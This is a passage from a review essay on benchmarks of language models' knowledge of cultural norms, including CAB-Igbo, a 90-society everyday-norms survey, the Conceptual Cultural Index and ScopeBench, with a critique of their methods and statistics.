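| GPT-4o, Indonesia | 87 | 75 | 66 |
| GPT-4o, Nigeria | 86 | 83 | 70 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, Indonesia | 79 | 43 | 37 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, Nigeria | 71 | 61 | 61 |

The first column supports the objection to benchmarks written by models and only approved by people. DeepSeek R1 found nearly all the answers that GPT-3.5 had suggested, even though a different company had trained it. Its score fell when people could add what they knew, and again when they could choose the subject. The customs it missed include *baseprah*, a communal meal in Borneo where people of different social ranks eat together.

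Part of the last drop may come from a difference in topic, since the fixed questions were all about norms of behaviour, while the tool let people write about anything. An answer can also be hard to find because it is wrong, or true only of the annotator's own family. The annotators rated the model's suggestions, but no second person seems to have checked the answers written with the tool, and the writers' bonuses depended on changing the text. CulturalBench's four-out-of-five rule would remove many wrong or family-specific answers, but it would also remove real customs that only one annotator's group practises, which Ziems and colleagues most wanted to collect.

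They also tested GPT-4o with web search. Its score fell from 69.7% to 54.8% for Nigeria and from 65.9% to 61.9% for Indonesia, although the second change was not statistically significant. They conclude that the answers are hard to find on the web. But if the search had simply found nothing, the score should have stayed the same. The fall suggests that searching made the model list fewer answers or more conventional ones. Having people search for each custom by name would better show what is online.

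Training on the new answers improved a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on other benchmarks. On BLEnD's multiple-choice questions, its accuracy rose by 6.5 points for Nigeria and 7.1 for Indonesia, with more than 16,000 questions for each country. The largest gain was 19.2 points on CulturalBench's Indonesian questions, but that was only five more right answers out of 26.

### Choosing an answer and explaining it

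Uzor and colleagues measured directly how much multiple-choice questions inflate a model's score. Their benchmark, CAB-Igbo, covers the Igbo, a people of southern Nigeria whose language has about 30 million speakers. It has 296 questions in both English and Igbo on family, festivals, food, funerals, proverbs and etiquette. The questions come from community sources. Native speakers checked each one and changed or removed those they could not agree on.

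Every question has two forms. In one, a model picks from four options. The wrong options reflect particular mistakes, such as making a Western assumption, giving another ethnic group's custom or generalising about Africa. In the other, the model must explain the answer in two to four sentences. The questions include how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five pieces and what makes a "good death".

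A native-speaking linguist rated the models' explanations for 59 of the questions, each asked in English, in Igbo and in a mixture of the two. On these questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the right option 97.2% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 26.0% of the time. GPT-4o mini scored 87.0% and 2.3%, and none of the other six models explained more than 4.5% correctly. All eight are older models, and today's best would probably do better on the explanations. They have little room to improve on multiple choice, since two of the eight already scored 99% or more across all 296 questions in English.

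Such scores suggest that the options may give away the answer. One question is about a proverb on sharing first within the extended family and then within the smaller household. In the Western distractor, resources must be "strictly divided" into equal portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism". Someone who knows nothing about the Igbo could reject this, because proverbs rarely promote absolute egalitarianism. Giving the questions to people from other continents would show how many can be answered without knowing the culture.

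Option order also affected accuracy. When the researchers shuffled the options, accuracy fell significantly for four of the eight models, including Gemini and GPT-4o mini, so some of these models' correct answers may have depended on the position of the option rather than on knowledge.

The scores for explanations also have problems, and the true gap may be smaller than it appears. One person rated all the answers for cultural accuracy on a scale of 0 to 2. Gemini's average of 0.531 over 177 answers implies that 46 earned a 2, two earned a 1 and the rest earned a 0. Either Gemini was almost never partly right, or the rater gave little credit for partly correct answers. The rater also scored cultural richness separately, but gave each of the 1,415 answers the same score for richness as for accuracy. Uzor and colleagues argue that an inaccurate answer can't be rich. That explains the matching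 zeros but not the matching higher scores, because an accurate answer can still lack richness.

Uzor and colleagues also had Gemini rate the other models' explanations. It agreed closely with the linguist on the quality of the language (weighted kappa 0.83) but hardly at all on cultural accuracy (below 0.12), which it rated far higher. They conclude that automated judges can't assess cultural accuracy. This fits the results of *JuICE*, where models missed most of the errors that local people had marked, but with only one human rater, it's unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the linguist being strict. Uzor's team plans to have two people rate the same answers.

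A technical limit made GPT-OSS 20B appear to know less than it did. The model reasons before it answers, and it often reached its output limit before giving an answer. About 60% of its multiple-choice responses were empty and counted as wrong. When the options were in their original order, 97% of the answers it did give were correct.

### What five annotators can establish

Five people are enough to catch an obvious mistake. If nine in ten people in a society would reject a false assertion, at least three of five people chosen at random from that society will reject it 99% of the time. This check would probably have caught CultureAtlas's claim that people in India don't commonly mix rice with chutney, if some of the five came from the south.

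They are much less able to show how widespread a custom is. The table gives the chance that at least four of five randomly chosen people report a custom, if each reports only what they do themselves.

| Share of people who follow the custom | Chance that at least four of five report it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 19% |
| 60% | 34% |
| 80% | 74% |
| 90% | 92% |

A rule that requires four out of five people to agree discards about a quarter of the customs that 80% of people follow and keeps about a fifth of those that only half follow. In a society split evenly between two customs, the rule will accept one of them as the single right answer 37.5% of the time. Even if all five people agree, the true share of people who follow the custom could plausibly be as low as 48%. Surveys of a thousand or more people can estimate such shares far more precisely.

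Annotators are often asked what people in their country usually do, and they may agree more in their impressions than in their own habits. For example, five annotators who learned at school that children should give up their bus seats to the elderly may therefore all report that children usually do this.

The calculation also assumes a random sample, which none of these benchmarks has. Myung and colleagues found most of their annotators on Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and recruited the rest directly. Ziems and colleagues used Upwork, a freelancing site, and acknowledge that their annotators needed reliable internet access and some English. These annotators were therefore probably better educated and better off than most Nigerians or Indonesians. Recruiting 50 more people the same way would make any agreement look more convincing without making the sample more representative.

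The difficulty grows as groups get smaller. Uzor and colleagues told models to answer as a person from Imo, the state whose speech is closest to standard Igbo, or from Ebonyi, whose dialect appears less often online. Accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points, but the right option was the same for both states, so the test could not measure knowledge of local differences. To write separate answers for each state, the researchers would need enough annotators in each to tell a local custom from a personal habit. Ziems and colleagues had 19 Indonesian annotators from 13 ethnolinguistic groups, so at least seven of the groups had only one annotator.

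## Norms measured by population surveys

Measuring how far people accept a custom requires a survey, though five annotators can confirm that it exists. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) presents the Global Study of Everyday Norms, in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated the same everyday behaviours between July 2023 and May 2024. The team designed the survey to study people, and three members later used it to test language models.

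### Ratings from 90 societies

The survey combines 15 behaviours, including talking, eating, crying, bargaining, flirting and reading a newspaper, with 10 situations, including a funeral, a library, a job interview, a bus and a party. This gives 150 scenarios, such as singing on a bus. Local collaborators translated the English questionnaire, producing 41 versions.

Participants rated how appropriate scenarios were on a six-point scale, which the researchers coded from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each person rated a random selection of the 150 scenarios, so a society's average for one scenario is based on a median of 54 ratings. Collaborators in Saudi Arabia had to leave out kissing to satisfy local ethics reviewers, and those in Kuwait left out kissing and flirting.

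An average rating can show differences that a binary label hides. Suppose flirting on a bus averages −0.3 in one society and −2.2 in another. With only two labels, flirting would be labelled unacceptable in both, although it would probably meet much stronger disapproval in the second. A third society averaging +0.3 would get the opposite label from the first, although the two hardly differ. The researchers also don't have to discard scenarios that divide people, because every rating counts towards the average.

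A society's average answer can hide disagreement within it. If half of a society answers −2.5 and half answers +2.5, the average is zero, the same as in a society split evenly between the two middle steps. The questions also have to make sense in all 90 societies, so the survey leaves out local customs such as red envelopes or leaving food on a plate in Egypt.

### Two ways to be wrong about a difference

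In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They prompted each model to imagine people from a named society rating a scenario and to estimate their average rating. They collected five answers from each model for every society and scenario, about 67,000 per model, and averaged each set of five.

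They then compared the estimates with the survey, one scenario at a time. *Compression* is the spread of the model's estimates across societies divided by the spread in the survey, with spread measured as the standard deviation (SD):

compression = SD of the model's estimates / SD of the survey averages

A value below 1 means the model makes societies look too alike. The *cross-cultural correlation* is the Pearson correlation between the model's estimates and the survey averages across societies. It is 1 if the estimates rise and fall exactly in line with the survey averages, around 0 if the two are unrelated, and negative if the estimates tend to be higher where the survey averages are lower. Eriksson and colleagues averaged both figures over the 150 scenarios.

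A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The table shows one scenario in three invented societies, with the estimates of three invented models.

| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Compression | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey average | −1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | | |
| Model X | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Model Y | 0.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| Model Z | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

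Model X ranks the societies in the right order but shrinks the gaps between them to a fifth of their real size. Model Y gets the size of the differences exactly right but ranks the most permissive society as the strictest. Model Z performs about as well as the best real model.

### What the four models scored

The last column below gives a different correlation, which compares the 150 scenarios within one society and is then averaged over societies.

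| Model | Compression | Cross-cultural correlation | Correlation within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

All four models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. They also did poorly at identifying which societies were stricter. A correlation of 0.33 means the estimates account for about 11% of the variation between societies. Depending on the model, 49% to 66% of scenarios had a correlation below 0.30.

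Some of the shortfall comes from the survey. Each average rests on only about 54 ratings, so chance variation makes societies look more different than they are, and no model can predict it. Eriksson and colleagues split the respondents into two halves, compared the results, and estimated that even a perfect model would reach a correlation of only about 0.90. Correcting for this noise and for inconsistency in the models' answers raised the correlations to between 0.26 and 0.40. After correction for the survey's noise, compression was between 0.47 and 0.54.

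The researchers tested GPT-5 first and looked for patterns in its answers. Before querying the other three models, they registered the predictions that average compression would be clearly below 1 and that the correlation would be higher for behaviours people consider vulgar. Both predictions held for all three models. The other results are exploratory. The researchers later found that a software fault had excluded most of GPT-5's ratings from the first analysis. Including them changed its compression from 0.58 to 0.49 and its correlation from 0.21 to 0.27, but the registered tests covered only the other models.

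Low compression can reduce error. A person who doesn't know which of two societies is stricter will usually be less wrong if she guesses that they are similar. Squared error is smallest when compression roughly equals the correlation, so a model with a correlation of 0.27 should have a compression of about 0.27, and GPT-5's was 0.49. In that sense, the models exaggerated the differences between societies, given how weakly their estimates correlated with the survey results. A developer could stretch a model's estimates until compression reached 1, but the errors would grow, so the weak correlation is the more serious finding.

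Within a society, the models' ratings were spread 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely across scenarios as the respondents' ratings, so they weren't cautious in general, either.

The models were no better at differences over time. An earlier survey had covered 120 of the scenarios in 26 of the societies between 2000 and 2003, so Eriksson and colleagues also had the models estimate ratings from twenty years ago. Three of the four models got the direction of change right for 46% to 52% of scenarios. Always answering "more permissive now" would have been right for 56%, and only Gemini, with 65%, did better.

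### Why kissing is easier than talking

The correlations varied widely between behaviours. GPT-5's correlation was 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for cursing, but 0.12 for bargaining, 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The other models' correlations followed much the same order.

Some survey participants had also said whether a person who disapproves of a behaviour would mainly object that it is vulgar, that it is inconsiderate or that it lacks sense. The models' average accuracy was higher for behaviours where more participants chose "vulgar", with a correlation of 0.88 across the 15 behaviours. The relation remained (partial correlations of 0.48 to 0.54) when the researchers adjusted for the size of the differences between societies, which might be larger for vulgar behaviour and therefore easier to predict. Inconsiderateness had almost no relation to accuracy,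 and lack of sense had a weak negative one.

Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more about cultural differences in vulgarity. This is plausible, since travel writers may warn readers about kissing in public, but hardly anyone writes about whether Chileans object to talking in a library more than Latvians do.

Another possible explanation is that a model could estimate attitudes to kissing from a country's general reputation as conservative or liberal, without having learned anything about kissing there. According to the survey paper by Eriksson and colleagues, societies that put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity are stricter about vulgar behaviour, and these societies are also more religious. A country's reputation would be much less useful for estimating attitudes to reading newspapers. It is hard to tell these explanations apart with only 15 behaviours, three or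 four of them strongly associated with vulgarity.

### What models assume when no society is named

Users often ask about manners without naming a country. To test which society's norms models default to in that case, Eriksson and colleagues had them rate the 150 scenarios without naming a society in the prompt. The ratings from GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini were closest to each model's own estimates for the United States. Claude's ratings were closest to its estimates for Australia, followed by the United States. Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also among the closest matches.

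The distances are small, partly because the models give similar estimates for all societies. On a scale five points wide, the answers were on average 0.11 to 0.20 points from the model's estimates for the United States and 0.19 to 0.30 points from its average estimate for all 90 societies. When the researchers ranked the 90 sets of estimates by how close each was to the average of the others, the United States came between 40th and 81st, so the answers were not closer to its estimates simply because those estimates were typical.

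However, the models' default answers do not match what Americans told the survey. When these answers were compared with each society's survey ratings, the United States was only the 4th to 24th closest, depending on the model. Someone who asks whether it is all right to bargain in a restaurant, without saying where, gets roughly the model's idea of an American answer, which Americans themselves may disagree with.

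*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found a somewhat different default for values. The study had models answer survey questions as a "typical person" and placed the answers on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which was also used to choose NormAd's neutral stories. The answers fell in the Catholic European zone, not the English-speaking one. Naming a country moved them towards that country's real position but consistently not far enough, which resembles the compression in the norm estimates.

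### Smaller errors for richer societies

Eriksson and colleagues also calculated each model's average error for each society, after removing any general tendency to rate that society too strictly or too leniently. They compared the errors with the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. All four models made smaller errors for more developed societies, with correlations from −0.52 to −0.77.

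*Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates of moral norms in 48 nations with survey answers from 90,802 people. The estimates were more accurate for Western societies, which seems consistent with what other researchers report. The models also stereotyped other societies, especially those in the Middle East.

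For everyday norms, though, two features of the survey data explain most of the pattern. One is how much a society's average ratings vary across scenarios. If a model always gives talking at a party +2 and shouting at a funeral −2, it is off by 0.2 each time in a society where the real averages are +1.8 and −1.8. In a society where they are +1 and −1, it is off by 1 each time, even though it identifies the preferred behaviour equally well in both. More developed societies tended to have more varied averages, so the models' exaggerated ratings fitted them better.

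The other feature is how unusual a society's norms are compared with the average of the other societies. More developed societies tended to be less unusual. When the researchers put development, spread and unusualness into one regression, the standardised effect of development shrank to between −0.17 and 0.15. It remained statistically significant for GPT-5 and Gemini but not for the other two models.

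This adjustment may remove too much. Local knowledge matters most in societies with unusual norms, because a model that gave the same answers for every society would make its largest errors there. Spread and development are also so closely correlated (0.71) that the regression can't cleanly separate their effects.

A more direct test is how much of a society's departure from the worldwide average a model reproduces, where 0 means none of it and 1 means all of it. The models scored 0.18 to 0.29 for 38 Western societies (a group that includes all of Europe), 0.18 to 0.33 for Africa and 0.26 to 0.44 for Asia. The models' estimates were closer to Western ratings overall, but they didn't reproduce more of a Western society's departure from the average.

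### Why models do so well on American norms

Eriksson and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by a team that included all three of them, which found that models estimate everyday norms in the United States more accurately than most people do. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), used ratings from 555 Americans of 37 behaviours in 15 situations, on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers had models estimate the average rating for each of the 555 combinations of behaviour and situation, then measured how far each model and each participant was from that average.

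GPT-4.5 was closer to the average than every participant. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were closer than 98% to 99.5% of participants. Participants could only give whole numbers, and when the researchers rounded these models' estimates to match, the range was 96% to 98.7%.

The comparison favours the models, because they had to predict the average while people gave their own ratings. If half the participants rate something 3 and the other half 7, the average is 5. A model that answers 5 has no error, but every participant is off by 2, including those who know how divided opinion is. Strimling and colleagues argue that the comparison is still meaningful, because a rating of appropriateness is partly a report of what one's society thinks. They also suggest a fairer test, in which people predict the average too.

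The models' estimates were still good, and GPT-4.5's accounted for 89% of the variation between scenarios. One of its larger errors was on reading in church, which it estimated at 2.7, while participants' ratings averaged 6.4. Strimling and colleagues suspect that participants thought of hymns and scripture, while the model took "reading" to mean something private and possibly disruptive.

A model can be accurate on American norms but inaccurate on cultural differences, because the two studies make different comparisons. The American study compares scenarios within one society, while the 90-society study compares societies on a single scenario. The survey paper by Eriksson and colleagues reports that norms vary far more across situations than across societies. If people nearly everywhere think that laughing out loud is worse at a funeral than at a party, a program could give every society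 the worldwide average for each scenario and still do well within each society. Its compression would be zero, and it would have no information about how societies differ.

The same distinction explains some very high correlations in other research. In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) compared 20 models with a survey of 19 moral issues in 55 countries, and the best model, Claude 3 Opus, reached a correlation of 0.90. But they calculated it over all 1,045 pairs of country and issue. A model can therefore score well by predicting which acts people condemn almost everywhere, even if it predicts poorly which countries condemn them most.

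The finding that models outdo most people is also weaker outside the United States. When Eriksson and colleagues repeated the comparison with individuals in the 90 societies, the models beat an average of 46% to 82% of a society's respondents, depending on the model. In at least one society, each model beat no more than 17%. GPT-5 beat 99% of participants in the American experiment, but an average of 55% across the 90 societies and 94% in its best one. The two surveys used different scales and samples, so culture can't explain all of the drop.

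### How far to trust the survey

The participants weren't representative of their countries. Collaborators recruited whoever they could reach through email, social media and survey companies. The average age was 27, and on average about 70% of a society's participants were students. Eriksson and colleagues point out that the samples still match nationally representative surveys fairly well on some values, with correlations across countries of 0.85 for belief in God, 0.74 for views on gender equality and 0.73 for attitudes to matters such as divorce and abortion. These correlations support the large differences between countries more strongly than the small ones, such as differences in how people feel about newspapers at the cinema, for which nobody has representative data.

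To check whether relying on students was the problem, the researchers had GPT-5 predict the ratings of university students in 54 societies. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.30 with the students' actual averages, compared with 0.28 when the prompt mentioned only people in general. The researchers also found a correlation of 0.98 between the averages for students alone and those for the full sample, but this proves little because students made up most of that sample. If students in different countries resemble each other more than the general populations of those countries do, a survey of whole populations would find larger differences, and the models' predictions would look even more compressed.

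Careless answers may also have distorted the results, and the paper on the models does not test for them directly. Only 15,599 of the 25,422 participants passed the attention check, and the survey paper by Eriksson and colleagues reports that the pass rate varied widely between societies. People who click at random pull their society's averages towards the middle of the scale. If random clicking was more common in some societies, it would create differences between them that have nothing to do with norms and that no model could be expected to predict. It could also produce the narrow spread that made the models' errors larger in less developed societies. The survey's main conclusions held among those who passed, but nobody has published the models' scores for that group.

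The wording of the prompt seems to matter less. The main prompt mistakenly omitted a space before the behaviour, and adding it in a large subset of the data hardly changed the results. On 30 scenarios, the researchers also tried asking directly how appropriate a behaviour was, and using a scale from 0 to 100 instead of the original. Compression stayed between 0.41 and 0.55, and the correlations stayed between 0.22 and 0.33. Prompting in the survey's own languages improved the results modestly.

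The models also differed in how much they reasoned before answering. GPT-5 and Gemini typically generated about 300 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning for each estimate, while GPT-5.4 generated none and Claude had extended reasoning switched off. The registered plan was to run the three later models without reasoning, but Gemini's interface doesn't allow that. Both predictions held with and without reasoning, so the main conclusions don't depend on it, but a ranking of the four models would. The study also doesn't show how well models would do with longer reasoning or web access, which someone planning a trip might use.

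The test covers only four models, and developers have since released stronger ones. Eriksson and colleagues used some of these, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, to help prepare the paper but didn't test them. Newer models won't necessarily do better at this task. GPT-5.4 scored slightly below GPT-5 on both measures, although its lack of reasoning may be the cause. The survey's data are also public, so a later model could have trained on the averages it has to estimate. Collecting ratings of new scenarios in some of the same societies would show whether a higher score came from better knowledge of their norms.

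## Separating culture-specific norms from widely shared ones

Norms that hold almost everywhere, such as not laughing at a funeral, inflate the scores on any benchmark that includes them. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 questions in a true-or-false test concern widely shared norms and the other 300 concern local customs. A model that answers all 700 correctly and guesses at random on the other 300 will score about 85%.

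Mixing specific and shared content can also hide differences between models. *CaLMQA* (2024) compared models' long answers to questions in 23 languages. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus did about equally well on questions unrelated to any particular culture, but GPT-4 Turbo did better on culture-specific ones. The share of Claude's answers with the top rating fell from 56% on the general questions to 32% on the culture-specific ones. Topic may explain part of the fall, since many of the general questions were about health, while the culture-specific ones more often called for names and dates.

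Researchers can separate culture-specific norms from widely shared ones by asking a model for a yes-or-no judgment, having local people vote, comparing answers from several societies, or calculating a score that runs from general to specific.

### Verdicts from models and votes from people

Asking a model is the cheapest method, and CultureAtlas used it to filter its sentences. But a model's labels can differ greatly from people's. *MuBench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) translated English tests into 60 other languages and used GPT-4o to flag questions whose right answer might change with the culture. Language experts then judged flagged and unflagged questions in 16 languages. They agreed with 54% of the flags in Chinese but only 1.3% in Vietnamese. In Dutch, they marked 23% of both the flagged and the unflagged questions as culturally sensitive, so the flags did not help identify sensitive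 questions in that language.

The flags were more useful elsewhere. In 13 of the 16 languages, the experts were at least twice as likely to mark a flagged question as an unflagged one. The experts probably also applied different standards in different languages. Han and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to flag any mention of religion or a particular region, even when it didn't affect the answer. This did them little harm because they wanted to remove cultural content. A norm benchmark keeps the flagged items, so most of its "culture-specific" norms could be false positives.

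Local people can make finer distinctions than "specific" or "universal". For *CARE* (2025), native speakers who had lived in a culture for more than five years labelled questions as relating to their own culture, a foreign one or culture in general. They also noted whether each question concerned part of a country, a whole country, several countries or the world. Red envelopes, for example, would go under "several countries".

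Labeling a norm as culture-specific requires knowing whether it exists in one society and whether other societies share it, and local people usually know only the first. A Korean annotator can confirm that a table manner exists in Korea but may not know whether Vietnamese people share it. Outsiders may also think a foreign country is more uniform than it is. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), participants from several countries answered questions about scenarios set at home and abroad, and they agreed with each other least about their own country. High agreement about a foreign custom may therefore reflect a shared stereotype.

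### Comparing answers from several places

A more direct method is to ask the same question in several places. Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) did this within India in *Common to Whom?*. Five people from each of five regions answered 611 questions, such as what gift new parents usually receive. A region's answer counted if at least four of the five people agreed. All five regions had an answer that counted for 132 questions, but they agreed with each other on only 52 of these (39%). For example, people in the north, west and centre said that shops most often offer discounts at Diwali, while people in the east named another festival, Durga Puja.

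GPT-4o compared the answers first, and human reviewers then overruled 24.5% of its judgments on whether all five regions agreed. A model can thus be unreliable even when it only has to compare answers that people have supplied.

The 39% figure probably understates how much the regions share, because Madhusudan and colleagues counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers to a question about festive fabrics. Agreement within India doesn't show that a custom is specific to India. In three regions, people said that diners pat their stomachs to show they are full, a gesture people in many other countries would recognise.

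*C-Mining* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares languages instead of people. A program turns each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers representing its meaning. Texts about apples usually get similar embeddings in any language. The researchers grouped Wikipedia articles with similar embeddings and treated a group as culture-specific if it had at least five articles, with more than 80% in one language. The method finds terms such as the Chinese *jianghu*, a social world with its own moral order.

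Experts with native-level command of the languages rated the method's topics more culture-specific than CultureAtlas in all six language areas tested. Training data based on these topics raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on BLEnD from 82.6% to 85.8%, while data based on random Wikipedia topics lowered it to 81.1%. But the method finds topics rather than norms. It also uses language as a stand-in for culture, so it could miss a custom that Germans and Poles both write about and would treat one shared by Ireland and Australia as specific to one culture.

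### The Conceptual Cultural Index

Ohashi and Iyatomi (2026), in *Conceptual Cultural Index*, replace the yes-or-no label with a number. CANDLE had already ranked statements partly by how rarely web pages made the same claim about other countries. Ohashi and Iyatomi have a model estimate, from 0 to 1, how common or familiar the content of a sentence is in each country on a list. They average three runs and calculate:

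index = estimate for the target country − average estimate for the other countries

The index is near 1 if a practice is common in the target country and rare elsewhere, near 0 if it is about equally common everywhere, and negative if it is more common elsewhere. The table gives invented estimates for customs in Japan.

| Estimate for Japan | Estimates for other countries | Average elsewhere | Index |
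|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | All 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | China 0.5, South Korea 0.5, United States 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | China 0.5, South Korea 0.5, 16 others 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | All 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | All 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The second and third rows could describe the same custom, because its index depends on the comparison countries. Ohashi and Iyatomi present this as an advantage, since users can decide whether customs shared with neighbours should count as specific. However, an index cannot be interpreted without knowing which countries were compared. Their main comparison list is the 19 countries in the G20, which leaves out Vietnam and Taiwan, so a custom that Japan shares only with those two would look uniquely Japanese.

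The last two rows have the same index for different reasons. Nearly everyone in Japan follows one of the customs, which is also fairly common abroad, while only about half follow the other, which is rare elsewhere. A benchmark therefore needs to publish the underlying estimates as well as the index.

The researchers tested the index on sentences GPT-5 wrote about Japanese customs and about ordinary events that could happen anywhere, keeping 200 of each after removing duplicates and clear mistakes. They measured separation by the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen sentence about Japanese customs scores higher than a randomly chosen general one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For comparison, they also asked each model directly how specific each sentence was to Japan.

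| Model supplying the estimates | AUC, asked directly | AUC, index |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.816 | 0.884 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.803 | 0.796 |
| Llama-3.1-Swallow-8B (further trained on Japanese) | 0.842 | 0.945 |
| llm-jp-3.1-13b (Japanese) | 0.768 | 0.908 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.963 | 0.956 |

The index helped the Japanese models most. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did equally well without it, so a good reasoning model may not need the index to separate such sentences. The index is still useful because it shows which countries a custom is supposedly common in. As expected, the choice of comparison countries also affected the index. With gpt-oss, the median for the Japanese sentences was 0.82 when the other countries were Brazil, France and the United States, and 0.70 when China and South Korea replaced Brazil and France.

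The test was fairly easy, however. The instructions to GPT-5 gave "Wait for the train at the station" as an example of a general sentence and "Use the purification basin at a shrine" as a Japanese one. Customs that several countries share are harder to classify, and their labels are doubtful. For example, the instructions also gave taking off one's shoes at the entrance as a Japanese custom, but guests do this in Egypt, South Korea and many other countries too.

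### Lower accuracy on more specific questions

Ohashi and Iyatomi then used gpt-oss to calculate the index for every question in two existing Japanese tests, one of general common sense and one of moral judgments. They published the accuracy of three models in narrow bands of the index. The table pools the bands above 0.5 and gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Index | Questions | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.1 | llm-jp 3.1 |
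|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 0.1 or less | 583 | 94.0 | 89.9 | 96.7 |
| Common sense | Above 0.5 | 333 | 86.8 | 81.4 | 94.3 |
| Moral judgments | 0.1 or less | 3,217 | 84.6 | 83.6 | 92.4 |
| Moral judgments | Above 0.5 | 410 | 74.1 | 69.5 | 89.0 |

About 81% of the moral questions had an index of 0.1 or less, so Llama's overall score of 81.4% on this test mostly reflects judgments that aren't specific to Japan. It answered only 69.5% of the more specific questions correctly. The Japanese model's accuracy fell by just 2 to 3 points on each test. This suggests that the other two models lacked local knowledge, though the more specific questions may also be harder in other ways.

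All of these results depend on a model's estimates, which nobody has checked against surveys. The index is a difference between countries, and Eriksson and colleagues found that models estimate such differences poorly for everyday norms. The index probably still works for a famous custom such as washing at a shrine, but it would be less reliable for smaller differences.

Obscure customs are a bigger problem. The prompt tells the model to answer 0.5 when it is unsure. If it has never encountered *baseprah*, the communal meal in Borneo, it should answer 0.5 for every country, and the index will be 0. A filter that kept only high values would then discard the custom as if it were widely shared, although a test of local knowledge needs such customs. A separate "unknown" answer would distinguish them from norms that are widely shared.

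### ScopeBench: whom a norm applies to

*ScopeBench* tests whether models can distinguish culture-specific norms from universal ones. It has 3,323 norms, including 2,348 from 49 countries that are labelled specific. These were drawn from existing collections and a survey that asked residents for rules outsiders might not know. The other 975 are labelled universal and come from human-rights documents, safety and ethics datasets, medical codes and theories of values. Three annotators reviewed each of 4,345 candidate norms, and the researchers kept a norm if at least two annotators accepted its proposed label.

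The benchmark distinguishes three errors. *Scope inflation* means treating one culture's norm as binding on everyone, such as telling a Brazilian that she must not stand chopsticks upright in rice. *Scope deflation* means treating a universal norm as local, such as presenting the ban on torture as a Scandinavian custom. *Scope displacement* means attributing a norm to the wrong country.

The researchers tested 21 models on four tasks. Each model first labelled each norm as universal or specific from the norm's text alone. It then chose among four countries, "universal" and "none of the above". In the third task, it answered a yes-or-no question about each of the four countries. Finally, it judged the accuracy of a misleading statement about the norm. The table gives error rates for five of the models, in percent.

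| Model | Text alone: inflation | Text alone: deflation | Each country separately: inflation | Each country separately: deflation | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.4 | 70.0 | 10.7 | 0.2 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.1 | 46.9 | 8.6 | 0.2 | 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.5 | 23.2 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.2 | 12.8 | 10.1 | 0.1 | 32.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.1 | 0.5 | 33.0 | 1.4 | 41.8 |

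When models labelled the text alone, 14 of the 21 made deflation errors more often than inflation errors. When they judged each country separately, all 21 made inflation errors more often. In the multiple-choice task, nearly every model's most common mistake was picking the wrong country, which happened for 12% to 32% of the specific norms.

Part of this reversal comes from the tasks defining errors differently, although *ScopeBench* describes the definitions as identical. In the first task, inflation means calling a specific norm universal. In the country-by-country task, it means saying "yes" to any country other than the one credited with the norm. A model that accepts both China and Japan for the chopsticks rule is therefore counted as inflating it, even though it hasn't called the rule universal. Choosing Japan in the multiple-choice task would have counted as displacement. Deflation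 errors are also easier to avoid country by country, because the question asks whether a norm such as a ban on torture is *specifically* tied to, say, Kenya, and the answer is obviously no.

A model's general readiness to say "yes" also affects its inflation rate. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest rate, at 33%, and rejected the credited country for 34% of the specific norms. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest, at 3%, but it rejected the credited country for 78% of them, so its low inflation rate is poor evidence that it knows where a norm applies.

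### Misleading statements

For the final task, GPT-5.5 wrote 5,671 statements that presented a norm with the wrong scope. It also judged the models' replies, marking a reply as harmful if the model accepted the statement or gave other incorrect guidance. Six models had labelled at least 97% of the norms correctly, but they gave harmful replies to 40–42% of the statements. GPT-4.1, the worst at labelling, gave slightly fewer harmful replies than any of the six. Across the 21 models, labelling accuracy had almost no correlation (0.09) with harmful replies. *ScopeBench* concludes that knowing a norm's scope doesn't ensure that a model will use that knowledge.

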